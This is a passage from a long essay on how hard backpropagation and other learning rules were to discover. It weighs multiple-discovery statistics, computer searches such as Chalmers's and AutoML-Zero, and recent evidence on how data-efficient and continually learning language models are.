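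Li and colleagues looked for multiples in citation records covering more than 40 million papers. They used the "disruption index", which is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 80 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/160 = 0.25. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers with an index above 0.2. Papers that had displaced the same older reference counted as multiples.

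A few older papers had far more successors of this kind than a Poisson distribution allows. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's list, Simonton's later list and the protein database. Under Price's model, in the example of a thousand problems, those with eight solvers would be about 20,000 times rarer than those with two. If frequency fell with the cube of the number of discoverers, they would be only 64 times rarer.

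The citation method's main weakness is that two papers can displace the same reference without being independent. Li and colleagues give the double helix as an example of a multiple, discovered by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray images before he and Crick built their model. The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one discoverer's paper cites the other's, the index treats later papers that cite both as if they still depended on older work. A single missing citation can move the score from one extreme to the other.

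The long tail also appears in lists that people compiled by hand, so this method is not the only evidence for it. It could arise because some discoveries are much easier or more sought after than others, so that no single rate fits them all, or because discoverers influence one another. A large number of arrivals is informative about the discovery under the first explanation, but less so under the second.

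### Odds for an easy rule and a hard one

Suppose that an easy rule would receive four independent arrivals on average in some period, and a hard rule 0.1, or one arrival in ten such periods. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for learning rules. If λ is the expected number of arrivals, the probability of exactly k arrivals, given that there was at least one, is

P(k) = (λᵏ / k!) / (e^λ − 1)

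The condition is there because people rarely ask how hard a particular rule was to find unless someone has found it. Dividing the result for the easy rule by the result for the hard rule gives the odds:

| Independent arrivals | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 95.1% | 13 to 1 for hard |
| 2 | 14.9% | 4.8% | 3 to 1 for easy |
| 3 | 19.9% | 0.16% | 126 to 1 for easy |
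| 4 | 19.9% | 0.004% | 5,000 to 1 for easy |

A single discovery is evidence that a rule is hard to find, because an easy rule would probably have been discovered more than once. If someone finds a hard rule, they will almost always be the only one. Each further independent discovery multiplies the odds that the rule is easy by 40, the ratio of the easy rule's discovery rate to the hard rule's.

These odds adjust an earlier opinion. Someone who first put the odds at 100 to 1 that the rule was hard to discover should, after hearing of four independent discoveries, put them at 50 to 1 that it was easy. After hearing of only two, they should still favour hard by about 30 to 1.

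The answer also depends on the alternatives being compared. If the harder rule is expected to receive one arrival instead of 0.1, four arrivals favour the easier rule by only 8 to 1, and two favour the harder rule by 2 to 1. Four arrivals are therefore strong evidence that a rule is not extremely hard, but only modest evidence that it is not moderately hard.

The odds also need correcting for the long tail. Suppose the averages of 4 and 0.1 describe two classes of rule, and that within each class most rules have a rate below the average while a few have one far above it. If the rates are spread exponentially, four arrivals favour the easy class by 150 to 1, two favour it by about 2 to 1, and one favours the hard class by between 4 and 5 to 1. These odds are all closer to even than before, because the hard class now contains a few rules that several people would find.

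Undetected contact between the discoverers would matter more than any of this. Three people might have forgotten or concealed what they had heard, making one discovery look like four in the historical record. If a single discovery has a 1% chance of being recorded this way, a hard rule has about a 0.95% chance of producing a record of four, rather than 0.004%. The chance for an easy rule stays near 20%, so the odds that the rule is easy drop from 5,000 to 1 to about 21 to 1. If the 1% is raised to 10%, the odds are only about 2 to 1. After the first few names, checking whether the known discoverers worked independently is therefore more useful than looking for another one.

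### Counting the arrivals at backpropagation

Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. If ten societies share a custom, one cannot treat them as ten separate tests of why people adopt it, because some may have copied their neighbours. In 1975 Simonton worked on a way to calculate an "effective number of nonredundant cases" for such comparisons. A simpler formula, which statisticians use when all the cases are equally correlated, is

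effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the raw count and r is the correlation between any two cases. If r is 0.25, ten cases are worth about three, and no number of cases can be worth more than four. Nobody can measure r for the discoverers of backpropagation, but the formula makes clear why a long list of names may add little.

By a strict count, two people had the full method and no known contact with control theory, Rumelhart and probably Parker. That count gives odds of 3 to 1 that the rule was easy to discover. Parker's 1982 work survives only through indirect evidence, and without him the count would be one and the odds would reverse.

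It would be strange to call the rule hard to discover just because only one person had all of it. Counting only those who had the whole rule leaves out Linnainmaa, Kelley and Bryson, who had the backward calculation but trained no networks with it. If the calculation was the hard part, their work is evidence that others could do it.

A more generous count therefore includes anyone who found the backward calculation for any purpose, but merges those who may have shared a source. The control engineers count as one discovery because they worked from the same older mathematics, and Linnainmaa, Rumelhart and Parker are the other three. This leaves out the circuit designers, who started from control theory, and Werbos, who could have met it at Harvard. It also leaves out Speelpenning, and Baur and Strassen, because Linnainmaa's work was available in English before theirs, though nobody has reported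 that they read it. An effective number of four gives odds of 5,000 to 1, or about 21 to 1 if there is a 1% chance of an illusion.

Two independent discoveries is a low estimate for the whole learning rule, and four is a fairly high estimate for its central calculation. Either count is evidence that the rule was easy to discover, but only the higher one is strong enough to persuade someone who began with serious doubts.

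For the strict count, a rough estimate of Merton's missing denominator is 45 to 660 researcher-years of searching. Two discoveries in that time works out to one for every 23 to 330 researcher-years. At that rate, a field of 200 people who spent a tenth of their time on the problem would solve it once every 1 to 17 years on average.

However, two events give only a rough estimate of a rate. The usual 95% range for the true average behind a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, the same field would wait about 136 years. That would qualify as hard to design, but only if we use the highest estimate of effort and the strictest count, and if the two discoverers were unusually lucky.

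### The difficulty of posing the problem

When people arrive at the same answer, the way someone posed the question may have helped them. Simonton, in *Creativity in Science* (2004), recounts an informal experiment by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. On eight occasions, Simon told a colleague at lunch that he had data that followed an exponential curve for large values and a straight line for small ones, and asked for one smooth formula that would fit the whole range. Within a few minutes, five of the eight found the formula for the radiation of a hot body, for which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in physics.

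Simon took this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving. But his colleagues were good applied mathematicians and may have half-remembered Planck's formula from their studies, so their success was not clear evidence for his view. Even if none of them remembered it, Simon had already extracted the mathematical problem from the physics, and they could find the formula without explaining why it was true.

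Something similar happened with backpropagation. Moré's challenge led Griewank toward reverse mode, and *Perceptrons* gave Rumelhart a precise example of what hidden units had to do. The Harvard committee found the method trivial once Werbos had written it out as a calculation. The number of independent discoveries is therefore better evidence of how hard the rule was to derive from a clear question than of how hard it was to find that question. Still, control engineers, an analyst of rounding errors and a psychologist each found a suitable question through their own work, so finding one cannot have been very hard either.

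### Why the arrivals stopped after 1986

Few people in neural network research independently discovered backpropagation after 1986, because those most likely to do so had already read about it. Clancy notes that people capable of finding something independently are also likely to hear that someone else has found it. The scarcity of later discoverers is therefore not evidence that backpropagation was hard to find. The number of independent discoverers would probably have been higher if capable people had gone longer without hearing of the rule.

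Publicity also makes a single discovery weaker evidence that a rule is hard. Suppose that an easy rule is discovered independently at a rate of four times in the 26 years from 1960 to 1986, or about 0.15 times a year, and that the first discoverer becomes famous after one year. The chance of a second independent discovery during that year is 14%. Most easy rules would then be discovered only once, and a single discovery would favour a hard rule by about 1.2 to 1, rather than 13 to 1. Merton called discoveries that stay single for this reason forestalled multiples.

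Backpropagation had so many discoverers partly because the early ones were obscure. If Linnainmaa's thesis had become famous in 1970, Rumelhart and Parker would have learned the method from a textbook. The generous count would have stopped at two, although the rule would have been just as hard to discover. Merton thought rediscovery often works this way. When other scientists overlook a finding, someone has to make it again before it becomes part of the science.

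Publication alone does not stop duplication. When the US patent office began disclosing applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it granted a patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5% to 15%. Many of the later applicants either hadn't searched or were adapting an idea they already knew. News of backpropagation also spread slowly between fields. Griewank was working on a different subject, and he found reverse mode independently in the summer of 1987, nine months after the backpropagation paper appeared in *Nature*.

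Ignorance of other people's work does not by itself lead to rediscovery, though. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides lost access to one another's journals, and citations between the two sides fell by 85%. The titles of their papers grew less alike each year, even though the two sides should have kept producing similar work if most discoveries were inevitable. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

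Habit, rather than war, separated neural network researchers from control engineers, but the effect was similar for two decades. The engineers had the backward calculation, while the researchers who needed it for hidden units did not. This gap is a good reason to doubt that backpropagation was inevitable in any particular field at any particular time. But the work of separated groups tends to diverge, so their arrival at the same calculation is stronger evidence that it was accessible than if they had all been working on one problem.

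### Selection in the historical record

No one needed backpropagation in order to exist, so the selection effect that hides the difficulty of evolving intelligence does not apply to it. Whether the condition in the formula above applies therefore depends on how the problem was chosen. Someone who studies backpropagation because it succeeded should not treat the fact that it has at least one discoverer as evidence that it was easy to find. But Widrow and Rosenblatt chose the problem of training hidden units around 1960, before anyone knew whether it had a solution, so the later success is evidence. At the illustrative rates, the chance of at least one discovery is 98% for an easy rule and 9.5% for a hard one, which adds a further factor of about 10 in favour of easy.

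The same reasoning applies to other problems only if one includes the failures. A collection of successful learning rules leaves out the ones that people looked for and didn't find. Estimating how hard such rules are to discover in general would require a list of what researchers were looking for in 1960 or 1980, including methods that nobody has found, such as Sutton's missing method for continual learning.

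Fame also distorts the record because people look harder for the discoverers of famous ideas. William Poundstone (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, proposed half-seriously that independent discoverers of great ideas appear "in proportion to the time spent looking for them". Schmidhuber and Griewank have both looked for the discoverers of backpropagation. Suppose that four people find an obscure rule, and that each discovery has a 30% chance of reaching a historian. On average, the historian will know of only 1.2 of them. Simonton also suspected that the lists greatly underestimate the number of multiples, especially those with few discoverers.

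Whitty writes that mathematicians also tend to overlook simultaneous discoveries out of tact, because they consider priority disputes to be in poor taste. A well-known theorem in algebra bears only Joseph Wedderburn's name, although Leonard Dickson also proved it and gave the better proof. Potter found that people rarely write about minor inventions, so he could not check whether these have fewer discoverers.

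Historians searching for precursors of backpropagation have found real ones, such as Linnainmaa, whose thesis contains the calculation. The search can inflate the count only if they loosen their definition as they go. It mainly affects comparisons, since a rule with one known discoverer may look harder to discover than backpropagation only because nobody has spent decades looking for others.

People discuss backpropagation as an example of multiple discovery because it has so many discoverers. Suppose it is the most rediscovered of 100 rules. If each rule had an expected 0.1 independent discoveries, the chance that any would have four or more is about 0.04%, so picking the most striking case cannot explain the count. If each rule had an expected one discovery, the chance is 85%. A field of moderately difficult rules would therefore probably contain at least one with a history like backpropagation's,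 and most of its other rules would have one discoverer or none.

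## Learning rules found by computer search

When people discover a learning rule, it is hard to know how many attempts failed and what the discoverers had heard about related work. In a computer search, researchers can count the attempts, and separate runs do not share information. But the designers of a search choose the quantities, operations and tasks it works with, and they usually know the rule they hope it will find.

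### Evolving the delta rule

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) used a genetic algorithm to search for learning rules. This kind of algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones more often, swaps parts between them and makes random changes.

Chalmers's candidates were formulas for changing a weight in a network without hidden units. A formula could use four numbers: the connection's input, the unit's output, the correct output and the present weight. It multiplied each of these, and each of the six products of two of them, by a coefficient of 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4, added up the results, and multiplied the total by an overall scale. A string of 35 bits encoded the whole formula. The delta rule needs only two of the ten terms, for example

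Δw = 4 × (2 × input × target − 2 × input × output) = 8 × input × (target − output)

Each run began with 40 random strings and lasted 1,000 generations. To score a formula, Chalmers used it to train networks with random starting weights on about 20 tasks, going through each task's examples ten times. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise a single pattern. A score of 50% meant no learning and 100% meant perfect learning.

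The best formulas from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%. Two of the ten were the delta rule and two more were close variants. Chalmers estimated that the exact rule appeared in perhaps 20% of all runs with similar settings. One variant replaced the input with the input minus 0.5, so it also changed the weights of absent inputs. It learned as well as the delta rule, which suggests that a rule can learn such tasks even if it changes those weights.

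About one in 1.5 million possible strings encodes the delta rule at some learning rate. A run tested at most 40,000 strings, so random selection would have found the rule in about 2.7% of runs. The genetic algorithm found it roughly seven times as often, or about once per 200,000 tests.

How rare the delta rule is depends heavily on which terms Chalmers allowed. A random coefficient is zero a quarter of the time, so each unnecessary term makes the rule four times rarer. If he had allowed only the two useful products, about one string in 23 would have encoded the rule. If he had added the four products of three quantities to his original set of terms, about one in 380 million would have.

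Chalmers acknowledged that he could be accused of using prior knowledge. He knew that a formula built from products of two quantities would work, and he supplied the correct output and chose tasks that a network without hidden units can learn. The results also depended on the variety of tasks. When the search used only one task, the winning formulas averaged 89.7% on it but 53% on new tasks. When it used 20, they did almost as well on new tasks as on the ones used in the search.

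He thought that evolving backpropagation in the same way would require either a very complex encoding or one "rigged in advance" to allow it.

### Programs built from school mathematics

Thirty years later, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for whole learning programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction and one that learned from the correct answer. The researchers gave the search 65 operations, including addition, sines and multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), but left out derivatives, so the search had to find a way to calculate any gradient a program needed.

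Earlier searches usually started with more of the learning method already supplied. According to Real and colleagues, Samy Bengio's group searched in 1994 for a learning rule made only of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The group assumed that the network's gradients were already available, so the search only had to find a good way to use them.

Good programs were rare even for easy problems. In one test, programs had to learn a weighted sum of eight inputs, and a program counted as good if it beat a standard linear model trained by gradient descent. About one random program in 10 million did so, even though the researchers had limited the search to the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part. They gave the learning part exactly four instructions, the number that the delta rule needs. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion.

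Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on the 10-million problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones. How hard a rule is to find therefore depends on the search method as well as the rule. In a reduced version of the later experiments, none of the 30 runs of a basic evolutionary method produced a program better than a plain neural network. After four improvements to the method, about half of the runs succeeded.

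### How the search reached backpropagation

Real and colleagues tested whether an evolutionary search could find a way to train hidden units. They labelled the examples using networks with eight inputs, a hidden layer and one output. Each hidden unit passed on a positive sum unchanged and turned a negative one into 0. When the search used a single labelling network, the winning program had that network's weights written into it. When it used up to 100 labelling networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search found a program that learned the weights.

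For a weight into a hidden unit, the evolved rule was

Δw₁ = η × error × w₂ × (1 if the hidden unit is on, otherwise 0) × input

This matches backpropagation exactly, because the slope of such a unit is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The evolved rule for the weight from the hidden unit to the output was only approximate, although this was the easier part of the problem. It multiplied the error by 1 or 0, whereas the delta rule multiplies it by the hidden unit's output. The weights from two active hidden units with outputs of 0.2 and 3 would therefore get the same correction, even though the gradient for the second is 15 times as large.

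The paper's abstract presents this as a discovery in a vast space, but the researchers had narrowed the space a great deal. They removed the restrictions for a second set of experiments:

| | Search that found backpropagation | Freer search |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for predicting | 3 | 58 |
| Operations for learning | 8 | 58 |
| Instructions for predicting | Exactly 3 | Up to 21 |
| Instructions for learning | Exactly 9 | Up to 45 |
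| Examples | Labelled by networks with one hidden layer | Small photographs and handwritten digits |
| Parallel processes | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With 58 operations available for every instruction, instead of 3 for predicting and 8 for learning, there are about 400 billion times as many ways to fill the same twelve instructions, even before choosing which numbers each one acts on. Good programs are not necessarily that much rarer in the larger space, since it also contains other solutions. But the shorter lists contained only operations used in a network of this kind trained by gradient descent, including the step function that gives a hidden unit's slope. The search had to arrange the operations it was given, whereas Widrow's group first had to realise that they needed a slope.

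The network was also a very easy case for the backward order because, with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden unit affects the error by only one route, so there are no routes to combine. Real and colleagues noted that because their programs had no loops, a search for a deeper network would have to find each layer separately. The evolved program is therefore a special case of backpropagation, and a reader would still have to work out the general rule that Linnainmaa and Werbos stated.

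The experiments generally ran for five days. With a thousand processes, that is about 14 years of work for one processor core. The paper gives speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, so the search would have gone through roughly one to four trillion programs. The freer search used ten times as many processes.

### What the freer search found

The freer search started from empty programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, it produced a program that beat a network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent. The best program distinguished two kinds of object in new photographs with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the network.

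That program did not train hidden units. It added random noise to the inputs, multiplied pairs of the noisy inputs, and took a weighted sum of the products. It changed each weight in proportion to the error times the corresponding product, then scaled the whole set of changes to a standard size. Apart from the noise and the scaling, this is the delta rule with products as extra inputs, which engineers at Stanford had used in the 1960s. The program made predictions using the sum of the weights from all stages of training, a method that closely resembles a known technique.

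When Real and colleagues stopped steering the search toward backpropagation, its best result was an elaborate version of the older rule. This suggests that working learning rules are fairly plentiful, but that a search will not necessarily reach backpropagation first. The small images may have favoured the simpler rule, since an extra layer would have taken more instructions and brought little benefit.

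The choice of task also affected how often different runs found the same technique. In a third set of experiments, Real and colleagues started with the evolved network and let the search improve it. When training was limited to ten passes through the examples, all 30 runs arrived at a learning rate that falls over time, a standard technique. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. The technique was equally easy to write down in both cases but less useful with 100 passes. The number of people who discover a technique could also depend on how useful it is.

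### Searching for an unknown rule

Finding a new rule is better evidence of what automated search can do than rediscovering a known one, because researchers who already know a rule can keep narrowing the search until it succeeds. But finding a new rule is not evidence of how hard the known rules were to find.

The best example comes from reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) considered it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning. Their search partly rediscovered that idea, since the rule it found also used later predictions to update earlier ones. They developed the rule only in toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari games.

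Five years later, *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) described a rule that outperformed many designed by people. The rule is a neural network, called a meta-network, that takes in a learning system's predictions and rewards and determines the loss the system should reduce. The system also makes extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning, and the search determined how they were used. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others how varied the system's future choices would be.

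The meta-network began with random weights. Hundreds of systems used it to learn in parallel, and the researchers calculated how to change its weights so that the systems would do better. They developed one version on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the search to develop a second version, and tested both versions on further games, including NetHack and Sokoban. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these tests, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

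This search started with much more built in than Chalmers's or the AutoML-Zero experiments did. The researchers supplied neural networks, rewards and the idea of learning by reducing a loss. They also used gradients to improve the meta-network, which meant differentiating through the systems' learning. To save memory, they used checkpointing, which Griewank had described for reverse-mode differentiation. DiscoRL is therefore a new rule that depends on backpropagation.

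A meta-network is also hard to compare with other rules. Chalmers could recognise the delta rule from two coefficients, but two meta-networks with different weights might implement the same rule without anyone noticing. The search methods are hard to compare too, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of such comparisons in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

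### Language models that have read the answer

Language models can reason about a problem instead of trying millions of formulas, which makes them more like human discoverers. But their training data contain many explanations of backpropagation, so a model that derives it may only be reproducing them.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to get around this by training three models to forget a chosen algorithm. They rewarded the models for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, then gave them programming problems that required it. They did this for 20 classic algorithms, none of which was a learning rule.

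Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints. Success rates on the rest varied widely. For example, the three models recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes in 9%, 56% and 88% of attempts. None recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, even with a general hint, but two did so with step-by-step instructions.

The failures are weak evidence about language models in general, because these models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of 2026. The successes are uncertain too, since the models may not have forgotten everything. Zhao and colleagues also told the models how fast the algorithm had to be, which was a useful hint that a fast method exists, as Moré's challenge was for Griewank.

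A cleaner approach uses a model whose training data does not contain the answer. *Introducing talkie* presents a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931, and proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter and Turing's theory of computation. Such a model could have learned calculus, but nothing about artificial neurons, the delta rule or the optimal control of the 1950s. If it derived backpropagation, that would be strong evidence that the rule does not depend on those later ideas.

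The result would still depend on how the experimenter described the problem. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) includes three prompts that ask a model to help invent backpropagation. The first asks only for a way to train a network to recognise images, and the second for a way to adjust its weights. The third describes the network as a chain of functions and asks how sensitive the output is to changes in the early layers. This third prompt, like the question Simon asked his colleagues at lunch, leaves little to work out except the mathematics, so success with it would count for much less than success with the first.

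### Bearing on the three views

Chalmers's experiment gives the strongest support to the view that learning rules are easy to find. His search used no information about gradients, yet it reached the delta rule in about one run in five. A present-day laptop could test as many formulas in minutes, and a modern random search could find even the version with odds of one in 380 million. The delta rule is easy to find for anyone who knows which quantities might matter.

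The search is less clear evidence of how hard backpropagation is for people to discover. Its trillions of attempts overstate the difficulty of deriving the rule, because the program assembled random instructions, whereas Rumelhart could use calculus to work the rule out in a few lines. But the program was given a short list of operations, and Rumelhart had the added difficulty of deciding for himself which ideas to use.

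These searches give some support to the common-source view. Separate runs had no contact, but they shared an encoding that someone had chosen with the answer in mind. Chalmers's two exact rediscoveries in ten runs were therefore not independent in the sense that matters for human history. The same could be true of discoveries by people who never met but learned the same mathematics. AutoML-Zero weakens one version of this view, because its search reached a form of backpropagation without derivatives or control theory among its operations.

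DiscoRL is some evidence against the wrong-rule view, since it shows that an automated search could still find a useful new rule. But its designers could measure success by game scores, whereas a search for the continual learning method that Sutton considers missing would need tasks that reward keeping old skills while learning new ones. Chalmers found, using a single task, that a search can produce a rule that does well on that task and almost nothing else.

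## Whether the rules that were found are the ones that matter

The wrong-rule view holds that the delta rule and backpropagation, even if they were easy to find, may be only part of what learning requires. Evidence for judging this view includes what researchers had to add before backpropagation worked on a large scale and what the resulting systems still do badly.

### What researchers added after 1986

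The networks in the 1986 paper had a few hundred weights at most. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used backpropagation to train a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, around 50 billion times as many as the 1986 demonstration, which an IBM 704 could have run in half an hour. Nobody in 1986 had computers powerful enough for this, or that many labelled photographs.

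Larger networks also needed design changes, mostly because gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers. The slope of a sigmoid, h(1 − h), is never more than 0.25, so ten layers of sigmoids reduce a backward signal to less than a millionth of its size unless large weights compensate. Researchers switched to units that pass on a positive sum unchanged, which therefore have a slope of 1 whenever they are active.

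The starting weights can cause the same problem. A sum of n random terms is typically about √n times as large as one term. If each unit has 1,000 inputs and the starting weights are around 0.01 in size, each layer multiplies the signal by 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32, and ten layers reduce it to a hundred-thousandth of its original size. Weights of around 0.1 would multiply it by 100,000 over the same ten layers. Weights of about 1/√1000, or 0.032, keep it steady. In 2015 two groups published networks in which extra connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The rate of change across such a layer is 1 plus the layer's own contribution, so a gradient can pass through a hundred layers without vanishing.

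The transformer, published by a team at Google in 2017, processes each word in a text using information taken directly from other words. It suits chips that do many calculations at once. Language models built this way learn by predicting the next word, so ordinary text supplies the correct answers without anyone labeling it.

Some of these additions are closer to engineering than others. Anyone who asks why the gradient fades can work out the better output function and starting weights from the backward formula. The transformer, which came 31 years after the 1986 paper, can't be derived as directly. But every addition gives backpropagation a better network or a better task, and none replaces it.

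Two episodes suggest that neural networks mainly lacked computing power and data. In 2006 Hinton's group began training deep networks one layer at a time with a different rule before applying backpropagation, and many researchers thought deep networks had needed this step. Within several years most had dropped it for tasks with plenty of labelled examples, because better starting weights, better units and more data worked just as well. In 2010 a Swiss group that included Schmidhuber trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processor, using distorted copies of handwritten digits as extra examples. Their best network misread only 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. Handwritten digits are an easy problem, so this result does not show that computing power alone would have been enough for photographs or language.

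### What the resulting systems do

By late 2026, systems trained by gradient descent do advanced mathematics, write software and complete many professional assignments without help. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics, while Fable led on software by 167 to 164.

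*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports tests of agents, which are language models that operate software to carry out tasks, on 120 jobs that more than 50 professionals based on their own work. Each job has five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one job, the agent has to find which later bug fixes matter to a chip team using an old version of a processor design, test and adapt those fixes, and finally write a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, with one chance to revise each assignment after feedback.

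These percentages make the work look worse than it was. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and an agent that misses even one on its last attempt fails the assignment and forfeits the rest of the job. An agent that passed three quarters of the assignments it reached would finish about 24% of the jobs and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is close to the actual result.

Gradient descent is therefore enough for much skilled work. McCarthy's worry that existing ideas might never be enough, however fast computers became, looks much weaker than it did in 1976. But a person learns such skills from far less material and keeps learning on the job.

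### Learning from few examples

Frank (2026) notes in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train even open-source language models on trillions. One trillion words is nearly 30,000 times what a child hears by that age.

Models do learn something from the amount of language a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. They made acceptable progress on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less with extra data than models trained on synthetic text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. They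 do much of their learning in the first 10 million words, and the gap with people narrows slowly after that. A child who heard a million words a month would need more than eight years to hear 100 million. The comparison with people is open to dispute, because people are asked whether a sentence is acceptable, while researchers infer a model's answer from the probability it gives the sentence.

Frank looked for a difference in how the learning proceeds. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age as

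odds ∝ ageᵏ

If k is 1, a month of listening counts as much at age two as at age one. If k is larger, later experience counts for more. If a typical child has a 5% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 6.6% with a k of 1, but about 55% with a k of 11. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and k was between 10.6 and 13.3 across the five datasets. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, a comparable measure was near 1.

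Frank's is the most specific evidence that children have something these models lack, but what they have may not be a learning rule. Frank points out that young children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, so they might learn more from each sentence with the same rule. Children also use the words they know to work out new ones. Large language models can do this too, picking up an unfamiliar word from a passage without any change to their weights (in-context learning), but only after reading far more than any child hears. Frank's evidence also comes from fitting curves, not from an experiment that changed how children learn, and parents' reports partly measure how well a child can speak.

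Results on new games suggest the opposite. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the model's launch day, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics.

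The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model between moves. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. At medium effort the figures were 38.6% and 98.4%. The weights were the same in both cases, and raising the scores took no new learning rule. The lower scores were largely due to limited memory, though they could have been mistaken for a limited ability to learn.

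Astra learned efficiently in the games, but each game was short and Astra had already been through enormous training, which a child has to do without. Its efficiency shows that gradient descent can produce a system that learns quickly, but not that gradient descent itself learns quickly.

### Learning after deployment

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, partly because training a network on something new can damage what it has already learned. For example, suppose that hot weekends bring the ice-cream kiosk 100 extra sales, and the forecasting unit has learned a weight of 50 for heat and 50 for the weekend. A run of hot weekdays with no extra sales then pushes the weight for heat to 0. The forecast for a hot weekend falls to 50 extra sales, although hot weekends still bring 100. Weights of 0 for heat and 100 for the weekend would fit both kinds of day,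 and the delta rule would arrive at them if the two kinds alternated.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* traces the finding to work from 1989. They have since tried mixing in stored examples, protecting the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, and adding new parts to the network. With language models, many instead leave the weights alone and keep what the system learns in notes or records it can read later. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats such memories, along with the weights, as a place where new abilities can develop.

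To measure how well this works, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built *Continual Learning Bench*. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. A system that learns these quirks needs fewer searches for later questions, until a change halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

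gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, reached 25.4%. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%. Systems often stuck to mistaken early conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

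That figure is low, but it is measured against the highest possible score, which a person might not reach either. Asawa and colleagues also used models from the spring of 2026 and did not test methods that update weights. Newer models showed a similar weakness in the later exam on professional jobs, where the chance to revise after feedback raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. That gain is better evidence about learning than the exam's main score, because an agent can pass an assignment with skills it had from the start.

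*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods and concludes that continual learning is not one ability. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning that kept changing the weights performed best when facts went out of date, but did worse when the reward signal was unreliable. If that is right, engineers may have solved part of the problem, while the rest needs better ways of changing weights.

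### Whether a new principle is needed

Sutton is still the best-known advocate of the view that something basic is missing. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two have founded, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that a model fixed in advance will always fall short, so the model must keep adjusting. Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary because "all learning is continual."

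On this view, researchers share the mistaken assumption that training is a separate stage that ends before use, just as Widrow's group shared a mistaken assumption about switches.

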